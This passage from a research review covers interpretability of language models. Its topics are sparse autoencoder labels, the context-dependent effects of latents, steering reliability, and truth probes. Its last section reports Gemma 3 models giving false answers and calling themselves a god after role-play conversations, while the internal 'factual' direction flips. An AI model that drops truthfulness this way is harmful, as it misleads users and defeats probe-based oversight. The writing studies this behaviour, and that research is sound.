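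These good average scores describe latents that work without much context, so they leave out the ones that matter most for the question of context. Each excerpt contained only ten tokens on either side of the active one, and many latents became inactive when the researchers cut the text to this length. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and every latent that failed on more than a tenth of its own shortened excerpts. These two filters removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries. The exclusion was reasonable, because a latent that needs a long passage would have failed the test for the wrong reason, but the study has no figure for the excluded latents.

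### Coffee in different contexts

Ronge and colleagues examined individual latents more closely by repeating several of Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model. They used public sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, and they reproduced the basic results. A latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences increasingly related to coffee.

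They then tested each word alone and with a few words around it to see how much this latent and two others with coffee in their labels depended on the neighbouring words.

| Automatic label | Where the latent is active | Where it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | "coffee" in any surroundings, even among nonsense words | some specialist terms, such as "ristretto" |
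| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | "Africa" in "coffee from Africa"; weakly on "coffee" alone | "Africa" in "zebras from Africa" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" | "coffee" alone |

Readers could not have predicted from the labels which context each latent depended on. This dependence isn't a fault in itself. A latent for coffee's origins should respond differently to "Africa" in a sentence about zebras than in one about coffee. Only the drinks latent has a misleading label. It is inactive on "coffee" and active on "poison".

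Other labels failed in simpler ways. A latent in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", and so also on "coffin". A latent labeled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was active on a photographer's exposure settings. Another, labeled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens, so almost none of its activity can have been related to the climate.

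*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey from October 2026, treats a label as a hypothesis to test against alternatives. One such test is whether the same description would fit unrelated latents just as well. Ronge and colleagues ran a related check on five latents in layer 18 whose labels all mention coffee. They wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for a latent about cafés, and measured all five latents on every list. The latent with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. Some confusion was inevitable because these latents overlap in subject, but the finer distinctions in their labels were little help in telling them apart.

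Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show that such failures exist and are easy to find. They say the examples aren't representative, so the study can't show how common the failures are.

### Writing the context into the label

Defenders of feature-level explanation can reply that these labels are incomplete and can be corrected. "Something that someone drinks" fits the poison examples better than the original label and uses no more words. For the layer 29 latent, "the token 'coff'" is shorter and more accurate than "references to coffee". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed that latent, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote about a casket, as one would expect from the corrected label. On this view, a part of the model that depends on context can still have a fixed description, as long as the description includes the context.

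The best evidence for the reply comes from neurons that detect a property of the surrounding text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found more than a hundred of them in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, almost entirely from the model's weights. The method starts from attention heads that spread their attention over a long stretch of text. For such a head, the attention paid to the word x at position i is approximately

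pᵢ s(xᵢ) / D, where D = p₁s(x₁) + p₂s(x₂) + … + pₙs(xₙ)

Here pᵢ is how strongly the head favours position i, and s(xᵢ) is how strongly it favours the word there. Because D is a sum over the whole text, the attention to each word depends on all the others. But for heads that attend broadly and whose attention depends little on the particular words, the differences between words average out, and D hardly changes from one text to another. Gibson therefore measured D on a single "calibration text" and treated it as a constant.

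With D fixed, every word in the vocabulary makes its own contribution to a neuron, and the context's total influence on neuron j is a weighted sum:

p₁cⱼ(x₁) + p₂cⱼ(x₂) + … + pₙcⱼ(xₙ)

The weights determine the numbers cⱼ for every word, including words that never occur in the calibration text. Gibson selected the neurons with large contributions and identified which words pushed each one up or down. For neuron 704, "favour", "colour", "London" and "BBC" push the activation up, while "favor", "color", "Texas" and "mom" push it down. This neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. It was inactive on the calibration text, so a search for its strongest examples there would have found nothing. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or computer code.

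The calculations all assumed that the current token was "the", so a label based on the token where neuron 704 is active would be useless. The label "the surrounding text is in Commonwealth English" is short and describes the neuron's behaviour well, because the neuron detects the context.

Gibson argues that the method is less vulnerable to the BERT illusion because the word lists come from the model and don't depend on which texts a researcher searches. The approximation was also fairly accurate on 1,000 web texts, where the predicted influence of the context had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true influence and left about 14% of the variation unexplained. It was less accurate on texts with an unusual proportion of common words, and it underestimated how much a passage from the Bible influenced the neuron for religious texts.

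Few current models meet the conditions this method requires. In the first layer, attention works directly on words and their positions, but in later layers it works on activations that already mix information from many words. Many newer models also encode position by rotating the queries and keys, and Gibson found that this makes it harder to separate the effect of position on a head's attention from the effect of the words. The result shows that context-dependence can be described simply, but only for one layer of a small model from 2019.

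### Several descriptions for one neuron

For deeper layers, researchers still have to work from examples. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one neuron needs one description. The system shows GPT-4o a neuron's strongest examples and asks for a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue. It then splits this explanation into single conditions, groups the similar ones, and keeps one from each group. Finally, it refines each condition over up to five rounds. In each round it tries eight new wordings and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations on further excerpts.

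Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three open models. Neurons in Llama 3.1 needed about five descriptions on average, and those in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 a little over two. After rewriting, the descriptions' predictions had average correlations with the true activations of 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama and 0.55 to 0.66 in the other two models. Rewriting the descriptions using feedback improved the correlations by 0.05 to 0.10. The versions with and without rewriting used the same number of descriptions, so comparing them doesn't show whether several descriptions predict better than one. The correlations are modest, since a description with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activity.

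Neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama shows what the result looks like. The system's first explanations mentioned words such as "calculate", the beginnings of comments in computer code, and faulty or unfinished code. After sixteen intermediate conditions, it arrived at six final descriptions:

- isolated symbols, or oddly placed or empty brackets, in code
- a plus sign, especially where it marks a newly added line
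- the "#" that begins a comment in Python
- code with errors
- unfinished fragments of code
- the first character of a line that begins a comment

Several of these overlap, since a "#" is often the first character of such a line. The word "calculate" has disappeared. A person might do better with "punctuation and gaps in computer code", which is shorter but less exact.

### What longer labels cost

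Adding conditions to a label reduces one error but may increase the other. Suppose the collection for the imaginary coffee latent contains 100,000 tokens from contracts. Changing the label to "coffee or contracts" raises precision from 50% to 100%, because every active token now fits. But the label now covers 102,000 tokens, of which only 1,000 activate the latent, so sensitivity falls from 25% to about 1%. To fix this, a researcher would have to find out which tokens in contracts activate the latent and add that to the label. Adding such details can always make a label more accurate on known texts, but eventually it becomes little more than a list of those texts and doesn't help predict when the latent will activate in a new text.

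Some of *NeuronScope*'s descriptions have this problem. For one neuron in Llama, an earlier method produced a label about the names of certain American university towns. *NeuronScope* replaced it with three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. The last includes the other two. A reader can't tell from the list whether a new town's name will activate the neuron strongly, weakly or not at all.

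More conditions also require more computing. With eight candidates in each of up to five rounds, *NeuronScope* may have to score 40 wordings for every condition, or about 200 for a typical neuron in Llama. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use on very large models or on every neuron of a model. Labels that need little context are easier to get right. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automatic labeller that tests whether a latent is active on texts that fit its label and inactive on near misses. After revision, scores on both tests reached 0.96 in the first layer, the best result of any layer. Latents there often respond to parts of words, capital letters or punctuation. In deeper layers, where more latents respond to meaning, good labels often took several rounds of revision.

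A longer label is more useful when the latent's behaviour is regular. A few words can describe a condition such as Commonwealth English or "something that someone drinks", so those labels are easy to correct. The labels of the insensitive latents that Tian and colleagues found are harder to correct this way. People could hardly distinguish the texts that activated these latents from the texts that didn't, so they had no obvious condition to add. Such latents were a small minority in the study, but it left out the latents that depend most on context.

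## When the same feature has different effects in different contexts

A label can correctly describe every text in which a latent is active and still mislead readers about what the latent does there.

### How later layers alter an effect

Removing a latent with strength f and direction d changes the activation at its own layer by −fd, which points the same way in every text. What later layers make of this change depends on the rest of the activation. Suppose an activation has two entries, c for coffee and n for negation, and a later layer contains two neurons:

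A = ReLU(c − n)

B = ReLU(c + n − 2)

Neuron A adds its value to the logit for "coffee", and neuron B adds its value to the logit for "tea".

| Text | c | n | A and B before removal | A and B after setting c to 0 | Change in the logits for "coffee" and "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She loves coffee, so …" | 2 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 | −2 and 0 |
| "She can't stand coffee, so …" | 2 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and −2 |

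The coffee latent is equally active in both texts, and removing it subtracts 2 from c each time. But it supports "coffee" after "loves" and "tea" after "can't stand".

Because of attention, a latent's effect also depends on other tokens. The latent can change how strongly later tokens attend to the token where it is active, and the result then depends on what information they receive from that token.

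### Steering that works on only some prompts

Early reports on steering mostly gave average effects over many prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each prompt. They used multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user, and the other didn't. To get a direction for the trait, they averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two answers. They then added this direction at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the trait answer minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of this logit difference against steering strength shows how well steering works on a question. A negative slope means adding the direction pushes the model away from the trait.

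The researchers did this for 40 sets of questions with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion). The slope varied widely within every set, and in several sets it was negative for almost half of the questions. An average over such a set would hide that steering often did the opposite of what they intended.

Some of this variation came from how the researchers built the directions. Although they had balanced the answer positions, steering often worked better when the trait answer was "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", and the answer that worked better differed from set to set. The directions may therefore have mixed the trait with the format of the question, so the result isn't clean evidence that context changes the effect of a well-chosen feature. In many sets, however, the answer format left much of the variation unexplained.

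The directions usually still worked when the researchers changed the instructions around the questions, though less strongly on average. Both models also tended to be easy or hard to steer on the same sets of questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines the models' activation patterns to find the causes of this variation. Other researchers have found directions whose effect reverses during a single conversation.

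### Latents that detect and latents that produce

A sparse autoencoder's latents are usually narrower than a direction averaged from a few hundred questions, but that may not make their effects steadier. Wu and colleagues had already found that a latent that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call latents that mainly reflect the input "input features" and those with an understandable effect on the output "output features".

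To tell them apart, they use the logit lens, a method that skips the remaining layers and converts a direction straight into scores for tokens. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent would promote if nothing later in the model intervened. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score measures whether strengthening the latent really does promote the listed tokens. The researchers strengthen it on the neutral opening "In my experience," and compute

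output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − r/V) p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked listed token, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking, the score roughly equals the increase in its probability.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its token list consists of forms of "hair". Steering with it made the model continue "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

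Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Latents in the first half of each model typically had high input scores but output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse pattern. Latents in between had low scores on both. This suggests that many latents in the middle pass information to later computations without being closely tied to particular words in the input or output.

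Filtering by output score improved steering. On the AxBench concepts, latents from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 0.546 after filtering, close to the 0.602 that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA but well below the 1.075 for prompting. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is correct relative to Wu and colleagues' earlier results. But Arad and colleagues' procedure already scored 0.293 without the filter, so filtering raised the score by a factor of about 1.9. In layer 31, it raised the score by a factor of about 1.2, from 0.387 to 0.470. Filtering also discards concepts whose latents have low scores.

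*From Input to Output* allows for this by comparing filters that keep the same share of concepts. In one filter, a language model read descriptions of what each latent responds to and how it affects the output, then judged whether the latent was suitable for steering. Across all shares, this filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the output score did slightly worse than no filter. The test used one layer of a smaller Gemma 2 model.

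*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected latents by how much strengthening them changes the model's next-token probabilities. In three models, this improved steering by an average of about 53% over selecting by the output score. The study also found only a weak relationship between how interpretable an autoencoder's latents are and how well they steer, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Keeping only latents with large effects reduced the correlation to about zero.

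A high output score shows that a latent can promote certain words. But the score comes from a single neutral prompt, so it doesn't show that the latent has the same effect in other contexts, where it could promote different words.

### Reading a latent's role from the weights

The model's weights give some indication of why many latents have no fixed effect on the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each latent with the parts of the model that it can read from and write to, without running any text. They ask four things:

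- which tokens' embeddings would activate the latent
- which output tokens its direction would promote
- how its direction would change what attention heads in the next layer look for
- how its direction would change how much attention a token receives from those heads

Liu and Deng tested whether each latent recognised a coherent group of input tokens and whether it promoted a coherent group of output tokens. For each test, they checked whether the latent's top ten tokens formed such a group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Three measures had to agree: similar spelling, similar embeddings, and scores concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of output tokens. In Llama 3.1, almost none did in the earliest layers and over half did in the last. Latents that recognised a coherent group of input tokens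 were common in Llama's early layers but rare after the first third of the model. The shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples, but the trends across layers were similar under other thresholds.

They then removed latents to test the predictions from the weights. For each coherent latent they tested, they measured how much removing it changed the logit of the token it should promote most. They compared this with the change from removing another latent that was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length. The coherent latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 logits for the coherent latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

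Other latents act mainly on attention. Some make a token concentrate its attention on a few kinds of targets, while others make a token attract attention from later tokens. Removing a latent that attracts attention changed the attention its token received by a median of 9 to 37 times as much as removing a comparable latent did. The ratios were larger for latents that direct a token's own attention. These latents are likely to have varied effects on the output, because what a head retrieves depends on the text. A latent that makes a token attend to an earlier name, for example, could help the model write "Mary" in one story and "John" in another.

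Liu and Deng tested each latent only on the text that activated it most strongly, so their results show that weights can predict a latent's effect in the most favourable text. To find out whether the effect varies between texts, researchers have to remove the same latent in many of them.

### Comparing a latent's effects across many texts

Hoang and colleagues do this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They applied it to activations after layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using three sparse autoencoders (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK) with about 65,000 latents each. The Matryoshka type trains nested dictionaries of increasing size and limits the average number of active latents.

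For each text in which a latent is active, they run the rest of the model twice, once from the rebuilt activation and once from the rebuilt activation without the latent. The removal effect is

Δ = logits(x̂ − fd) − logits(x̂)

It contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. A positive number means that removing the latent raised that token's score, so the latent had been lowering it. Both runs start from the reconstructed activation, because comparing with the original would mix the latent's effect with the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

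The researchers then compare the directions of the effects using the cosine, which is 1 for two effects in the same direction, 0 for effects at right angles and −1 for opposite effects. A latent's alignment score is the average cosine over all pairs of texts:

alignment = average of (Δₐ · Δ_b) / (‖Δₐ‖ ‖Δ_b‖) over all pairs of different texts a and b

Suppose removing a latent changes two logits by (1, 0) in one text, (1, 0) in another and (−1, 0) in a third. The two matching effects have a cosine of 1 with each other, and each has a cosine of −1 with the opposite effect. The alignment score is the average of these three cosines, (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. The score depends only on the effects' directions, not their lengths, so the researchers report variation in strength separately.

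A low alignment score can come from unrelated effects or from a more regular pattern, such as the three effects in this example, which lie on one line and differ only in sign. The method therefore looks for the simplest pattern that fits. A latent counts as having one shared direction if its alignment score is at least 0.8. If it scores lower, the researchers test whether its effects lie on one line with both signs, form a few separate groups, or stay within a small number of dimensions. They call effects that spread over many dimensions diffuse, and they call a latent's geometry undefined if it meets the criteria for none of these patterns. Each latent needs at least eight texts with a measurable effect, and the analysis uses at most 64.

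### Facts and operations

Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on what a latent does. They call a latent "value-like" if it is tied to a fixed piece of information, such as Paris, and "pointer-like" if it supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever is in the text. The names come from programming, where a variable can hold a value or point to where one is stored.

To find latents of both kinds, they used five tasks:

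| Task | What the model has to do | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence and repeat the word that followed it | Pointer-like |
| Word Content | Give the label that the prompt has assigned to certain trigger words | Pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Apply a rule about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | Pointer-like |
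| Token Translation | Translate a word after seeing examples, such as "apple" into "Apfel" | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Recall a city's country, such as France for Paris | Value-like |

For each of the first four tasks in the table, the researchers kept latents that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of the prompts. The prompts had many different answers, so a latent for one word would not qualify. This left 4 to 78 latents for each combination of task and autoencoder. For RAVEL, they searched automatically for latents that could make the model give another city's country, such as Japan for Paris, without changing its answers about other facts of the city. The search selected thousands of latents in each autoencoder, none of which had been kept for the other tasks.

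A latent that is active during a task may contribute nothing to it, so the researchers removed each of the smaller sets and measured the model's accuracy on questions it had answered correctly. Removing the nine TopK latents for Word Content cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity cut it to 93.6%, averaged over 20 random choices. Removing the selected latents lowered accuracy more than removing the matched ones in all twelve combinations of task and autoencoder, but sometimes only slightly. For copying with the ReLU autoencoder, accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for matched latents. These tests show that the sets matter as groups, but not that every latent in them matters.

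Very few latents had one consistent effect. The table's operations column combines the first four tasks and all three autoencoders, so it can count a latent more than once. The country columns leave out the 40% to 59% of selected latents that had too little evidence to test.

| Pattern of removal effects | Operations (239) | Countries, ReLU (7,715) | Countries, TopK (1,167) | Countries, Matryoshka (1,750) |
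|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Structure in a few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| One line with both signs, or separate groups | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

Even for countries, the share with a single direction was at most 1.2%. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France could make other countries more likely in one sentence and other languages more likely in another, or change the grammar of the continuation. This would explain why many effects vary within a few dimensions rather than along one.

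The difference between countries and operations is less certain because so many latents have undefined geometry. Among latents that received a pattern, structure in a few dimensions was much more common for countries (36% to 58%, depending on the autoencoder) than for operations (3 of 80). But two thirds of the operation latents received no pattern, and they may not resemble the rest.

### How much the variation matters

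These results come from one layer of one fairly small model, with prompts designed to separate recall from copying. Layer 12 is near the middle of the model, where Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores. Effects could be steadier near the end, where fewer blocks remain between a latent and the logits. For the same reason, effects were nearly fixed in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. So the finding that single directions are rare may not apply to the late-layer latents that work best for steering.

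The test for a single direction is also strict. A latent with an average cosine of 0.7 would fail it, although its effects would have a lot in common. The comparison covers the whole vocabulary, so it includes changes to tokens that had almost no chance of coming next. Two removals could lower the right answer's score by the same amount and still have a low cosine because they affected thousands of unlikely tokens differently. The method may therefore overstate the variation for someone who only wants to know whether a latent helps the model answer "France".

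Reconstruction error causes a smaller problem. Starting both runs from the rebuilt activation isolates the latent's contribution, but it also changes the input to later layers. Since their response depends on the whole activation, some measured effects could differ from those in the unmodified model. The accuracy tests avoid this problem because the researchers added the missing part of the activation back.

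A more basic objection is to measuring effects at the output. "Raises the score of the word that followed this sequence earlier" could describe a copying latent accurately in every text. Even if the latent performed this operation reliably, its effects would be diffuse, because it would raise different logits depending on the word being copied. Hoang and colleagues don't measure effects relative to that word, so they can't tell a consistent operation from an inconsistent one. They acknowledge that an effect could be regular close to the latent and spread out only later, and suggest repeating the analysis at successive layers. Tracing the paths through which a latent acts could also help.

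Their results are evidence against steering such an operation with one fixed push towards certain words. If the description of the latent's effect mentions "the word that followed this sequence earlier", a reader has to check the text to know which word that is. The description can stay the same across texts, but no one can tell the effect from it without the context.

### Whether a better dictionary would help

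Variation could also come from the autoencoder. If a latent mixes several features that the model treats separately, its effects will vary even when each feature has a steady effect. A much larger share of the country latents had structured effects with TopK than with ReLU, which gives this idea some support. However, the latents were selected separately for each autoencoder, and single directions were rare in all the autoencoders.

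Latents for individual words should be the easiest case because their labels leave little room for interpretation. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents in six models for ones that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". Such latents are rare; for example, GPT-2 Small had 364 among almost 295,000, and 91% of the 364 were in its first layer.

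For the removal tests, the researchers instead selected latents whose directions were close to the embedding of a single token. They removed each latent wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit. They counted each layer of each combination of model and autoencoder separately, which gave 208 cases. In 178 of them, removing these latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing other latents with similar activation strength.

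Many of the effects were small. Removing a latent changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the latents for numbers but only 13% of those for ordinary nouns. The effects also depended on depth. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with Gemma Scope autoencoders, the average drop was 0.02 logits in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. Across the Gemma models, removing early latents changed the intermediate activations 4 to 16 times as much as removing late ones. The study averages each latent's effect over all the positions where it is active, so we can't tell whether the effect varied between texts.

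Sometimes deleting a latent made little difference even at its own layer. Cho and colleagues used the logit lens to read the token's rank from the activation before and after removing the latent. They counted the token as "recovered" if its rank stayed within about twice its original value. With Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama models, the token recovered for 96% to 98% of the latents. With Gemma Scope, it recovered for 62% to 71% in the Gemma 2 models and 91% in a small Gemma 3 model. A different kind of autoencoder gave 68% on the same Gemma 3 model.

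This recovery differs from the one in GPT-2, where other attention heads took over after researchers removed three heads. Here the measurement uses the same layer, so later parts of the model can't have compensated. The remaining activation must still point to the token, either because other latents carry the same information or because the deleted one contributed little. A small effect from removing one latent is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the word's identity at that layer.

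Cho and colleagues conclude that a latent's causal role depends on how researchers trained the autoencoder. The contrast between Llama Scope and the other autoencoders is poor evidence for this, because no model in the study had both Llama Scope and another kind. Differences between the models could therefore explain the contrast. Comparisons within the Gemma models are stronger evidence. For 627 matched tokens, latents from BatchTopK autoencoders affected later layers more than latents from Gemma Scope did. The activation rule doesn't seem to explain this, since a controlled comparison of 142 latents found larger effects with JumpReLU, Gemma Scope's rule, than with TopK. Other differences in training, such as the data or the size of the dictionary, may be responsible. Researchers who switch to a new autoencoder for the same model should therefore test a latent's effects again, even if its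 label stays the same.

Better training could separate features that current latents mix, which would probably make the latents' effects more consistent across contexts. A dictionary could represent copying with latents that have fixed effects on the output, such as one for copying "apple" and another for copying "car". But it would then need a latent for every word the model can copy, and it would lose the single description that covers all of them.

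## When a direction comes to stand for something else during a conversation

A direction can separate true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation but rank false answers above true ones by the end. Lampinen, Li and colleagues observed this in Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). The direction and the model's weights stayed fixed throughout. A researcher who had labelled the direction "factual" based on the early answers would therefore have misjudged some of the later ones.

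### Finding a direction for factual answers

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then reword each one so that the opposite answer was true. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Because "yes" was correct as often as "no", a classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". The generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Other sets covered the topic of one particular conversation, with questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

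The researchers gave each question to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as the answer and once with "No", and saved the activation at the answer token. This let them compare how the model processed both answers, regardless of which one it would have chosen. They fitted a linear probe to 90% of the generic questions and tested it on the rest.

For a question q with true answer a⁺ and false answer a⁻, let φ(q, a) be the probe's score before the sigmoid. The margin is

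margin = sum over all questions of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose the true answer to a question scores 3 before a conversation and −1 after it, while the false answer's score rises from −2 to 2. That question's contribution to the margin falls from 5 to −3. If the conversation had instead lowered both scores by 4, the contribution would still be 5. A negative margin therefore means that the probe scores false answers higher than true ones.

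### Opposite day

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers fitted a probe using only questions with no earlier text. They then placed new questions after a short exchange in which the user announces that it is "opposite day", asks for reversed answers, and is given two examples, including the claim that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The probe's margin fell sharply after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both directions also reversed in Qwen3 14B, another company's model, though less clearly.

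Developers train models to answer truthfully, so without any earlier text, the true answer is also the one the situation calls for. A probe fitted on such examples could have tracked either truth or what the situation calls for, which explains the reversal. For their later experiments, Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the probe's training examples and still labelled the answers by whether they were true. A direction that only followed the requested answer would get these examples wrong.

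### Two conversations that reversed the direction

The researchers then replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't produced. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The pattern appeared about a third of the way through the model's layers, as soon as a probe could reliably detect true answers, and continued in later layers.

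The model's own answers changed along similar lines. The table shows how many questions it answered correctly.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

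After the chakras conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong and 95% of the general questions right. The correct answers to some questions about consciousness are debatable, which is partly why the researchers included the chakras conversation.

The margin also reversed when the researchers held the consciousness conversation live with Gemma instead of replaying it. They kept the user's messages the same except where the model's replies required changes. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Adding an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers partly undid the chakras reversal. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the true answers, but not far enough to become clearly positive.

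Reading about a topic had less effect than playing a part in a conversation about it. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun changed the margin very little. A story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did. The reversals were weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context.

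Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering. Their first direction came from the answer token, which is too late to influence the answer. They therefore fitted another direction just before the answer, to distinguish questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no". With no earlier text, adding this direction made the model say "yes" to chakra questions more often. After the chakras conversation, it made the model say "no" more often. On the consciousness questions, its effect was similar before and after the conversation. A steering direction that passes a test in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

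### Words that take their places from the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues studied a simpler kind of change in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations", 2025). They placed everyday words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a four-by-four grid, then gave Llama 3.1 a long list of words made by stepping repeatedly from one word to a neighbour. The list was the model's only information about the grid.

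For each word, they averaged the model's activations over its recent occurrences, and then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough text, the plot looked like the grid. To measure this without relying on a picture, they used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar activations:

E = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbouring words i and j

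Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to reflect what the words meant in this prompt.

Older associations didn't always disappear. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order, the two leading directions still showed the calendar order, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. Someone who looked only at the leading directions would have missed the new arrangement, even though the model's predictions followed it.

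A reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, gives a less ambitious explanation. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token into the current one. Induction heads then look for earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve whatever followed. If "bird" has followed "apple" before, this is enough to predict "bird" again, without any map of the grid. Copying from the previous token could also produce the grid-like plot. In the list, every word follows one of its neighbours, so over many occurrences its average activation becomes roughly

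mᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i)

where eᵢ is the word's original vector. Applying this formula once to 16 random vectors was enough to make the grid appear.

Ablation experiments partly support the reply. Llama normally put about 90% of its probability on valid next words. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut this to about 40% but left the grid visible. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 30% and destroyed the grid. Removing 32 random heads left the probability at about 85%. The formula doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, even though the previous-token heads are active from the start.

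The model also makes little use of the grid for other purposes. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the arrangement in three Gemma 3 models and in OLMo 2. The models continued a walk well when it was part of their own reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, although the arrangement was just as clear there. In another task, the models saw a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid they managed this about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's position, which shows that they could follow the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the learned arrangement largely "inert".

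A change in activations is therefore weak evidence that a word has taken on a new meaning for the model, and so is a reversal in a probe's scores.

### Three readings of the reversal

The results from Gemma's conversations have at least three possible explanations:

- The direction's meaning changed. It stood for truth at the start and for something else by the end.
- The direction always stood for the right answer in the model's present role. At the start, the role was that of a truthful assistant, so the right answer was also the true one.
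- The probe was a poor instrument. It picked up something that accompanied truth in the training examples, while the model encoded truth elsewhere.

The opposite-day control rules out only some versions of these explanations. Someone playing opposite day still accepts that the Sun is larger than the Earth but says the reverse, whereas a spiritual teacher may accept the claims about chakras. The table shows which answer each of three possible directions would favour.

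| Setting | Truth | The answer the situation calls for | What the present role accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier text | true answer | true answer | true answer |
| Opposite day | true answer | false answer | true answer |
| Questions on the topic of the chakras conversation | true answer | false answer | false answer |

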